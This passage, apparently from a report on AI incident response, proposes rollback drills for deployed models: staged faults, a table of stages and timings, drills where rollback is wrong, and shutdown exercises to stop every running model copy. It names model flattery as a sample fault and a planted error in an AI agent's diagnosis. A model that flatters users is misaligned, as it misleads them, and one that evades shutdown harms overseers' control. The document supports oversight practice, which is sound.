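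A company could avoid some of these problems by making rollback part of ordinary work. After each update, engineers could send a small share of traffic back to the previous model for an hour and check that it still worked with the current system prompt and software. This would reveal a broken rollback before anyone needed it and keep people's access to the tools, and their knowledge of them, up to date. It would require spare machines, and some users would briefly get the older model's faults. It would not give staff practice at the harder task of deciding whether to withdraw an update.

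### What a rollback drill for a model could contain

A realistic drill would begin before the on-call engineers knew that a rollback was needed. A small team could choose a fault based on a past incident, such as weights that make a model flatter people or a software bug that affects only one type of chip. The team would put the fault into a separate copy of the service and run invented conversations through that copy, so that users would not encounter the fault and staff would not see private messages. The on-call engineers would know that a drill might happen that month, but not when or what kind.

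| Stage | What the engineers face | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A few relevant complaints among many ordinary ones, with normal error rates | Time from the start of the fault until someone investigates |
| Diagnosing | Several recent changes, only one of which is to blame | Time to name a cause, and whether it is the right one |
| Deciding | An update that also brought real improvements | Time to reach a decision, and whether anyone was unsure who could make it |
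| Restoring | Several models and platforms, with the usual login system switched off | Time until the last copy is restored, and how many copies the engineers missed |
| Checking | An old model combined with a newer system prompt | Whether the engineers tested the combination and confirmed that the fault had gone |

The organisers should time each stage separately, to see where a team loses the most time.

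In some drills, a rollback should be the wrong answer, because engineers may otherwise learn to restore the previous version whenever they hear an alarm. The latest update could be harmless, or the old version could be unsafe with current requests, as it was at Knight. Other drills could contain no fault, only the usual complaints that a model has got worse, to show how often a team would withdraw a good update. Organisers could also plant a mistake in a colleague's work or an AI agent's diagnosis, so that the people checking it get the practice that Millstone's checkers lacked.

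An emergency shutdown needs a somewhat different exercise. Responders can miss a running copy of a model, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026. Organisers could start several harmless copies in different parts of the company and ask responders to stop them all. They would mainly measure how long this took and how many copies were still running when the responders thought they had finished.

Before a drill, the organisers should write down when they will abandon it, for example if a real incident begins or the staged fault reaches a real user. They should go through these conditions with everyone running the exercise, since Hope Creek's operators had a rule for stopping but didn't know it.

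A company could also test whether its drills work by choosing half of its on-call engineers at random to take part for six months, then giving everyone a fault that neither group had seen. If the trained engineers diagnosed it no better than the others, the drills would have taught them only the faults they had practised. A company with few on-call engineers would need to repeat the comparison several times, because differences in ability could easily hide the effect of the training.
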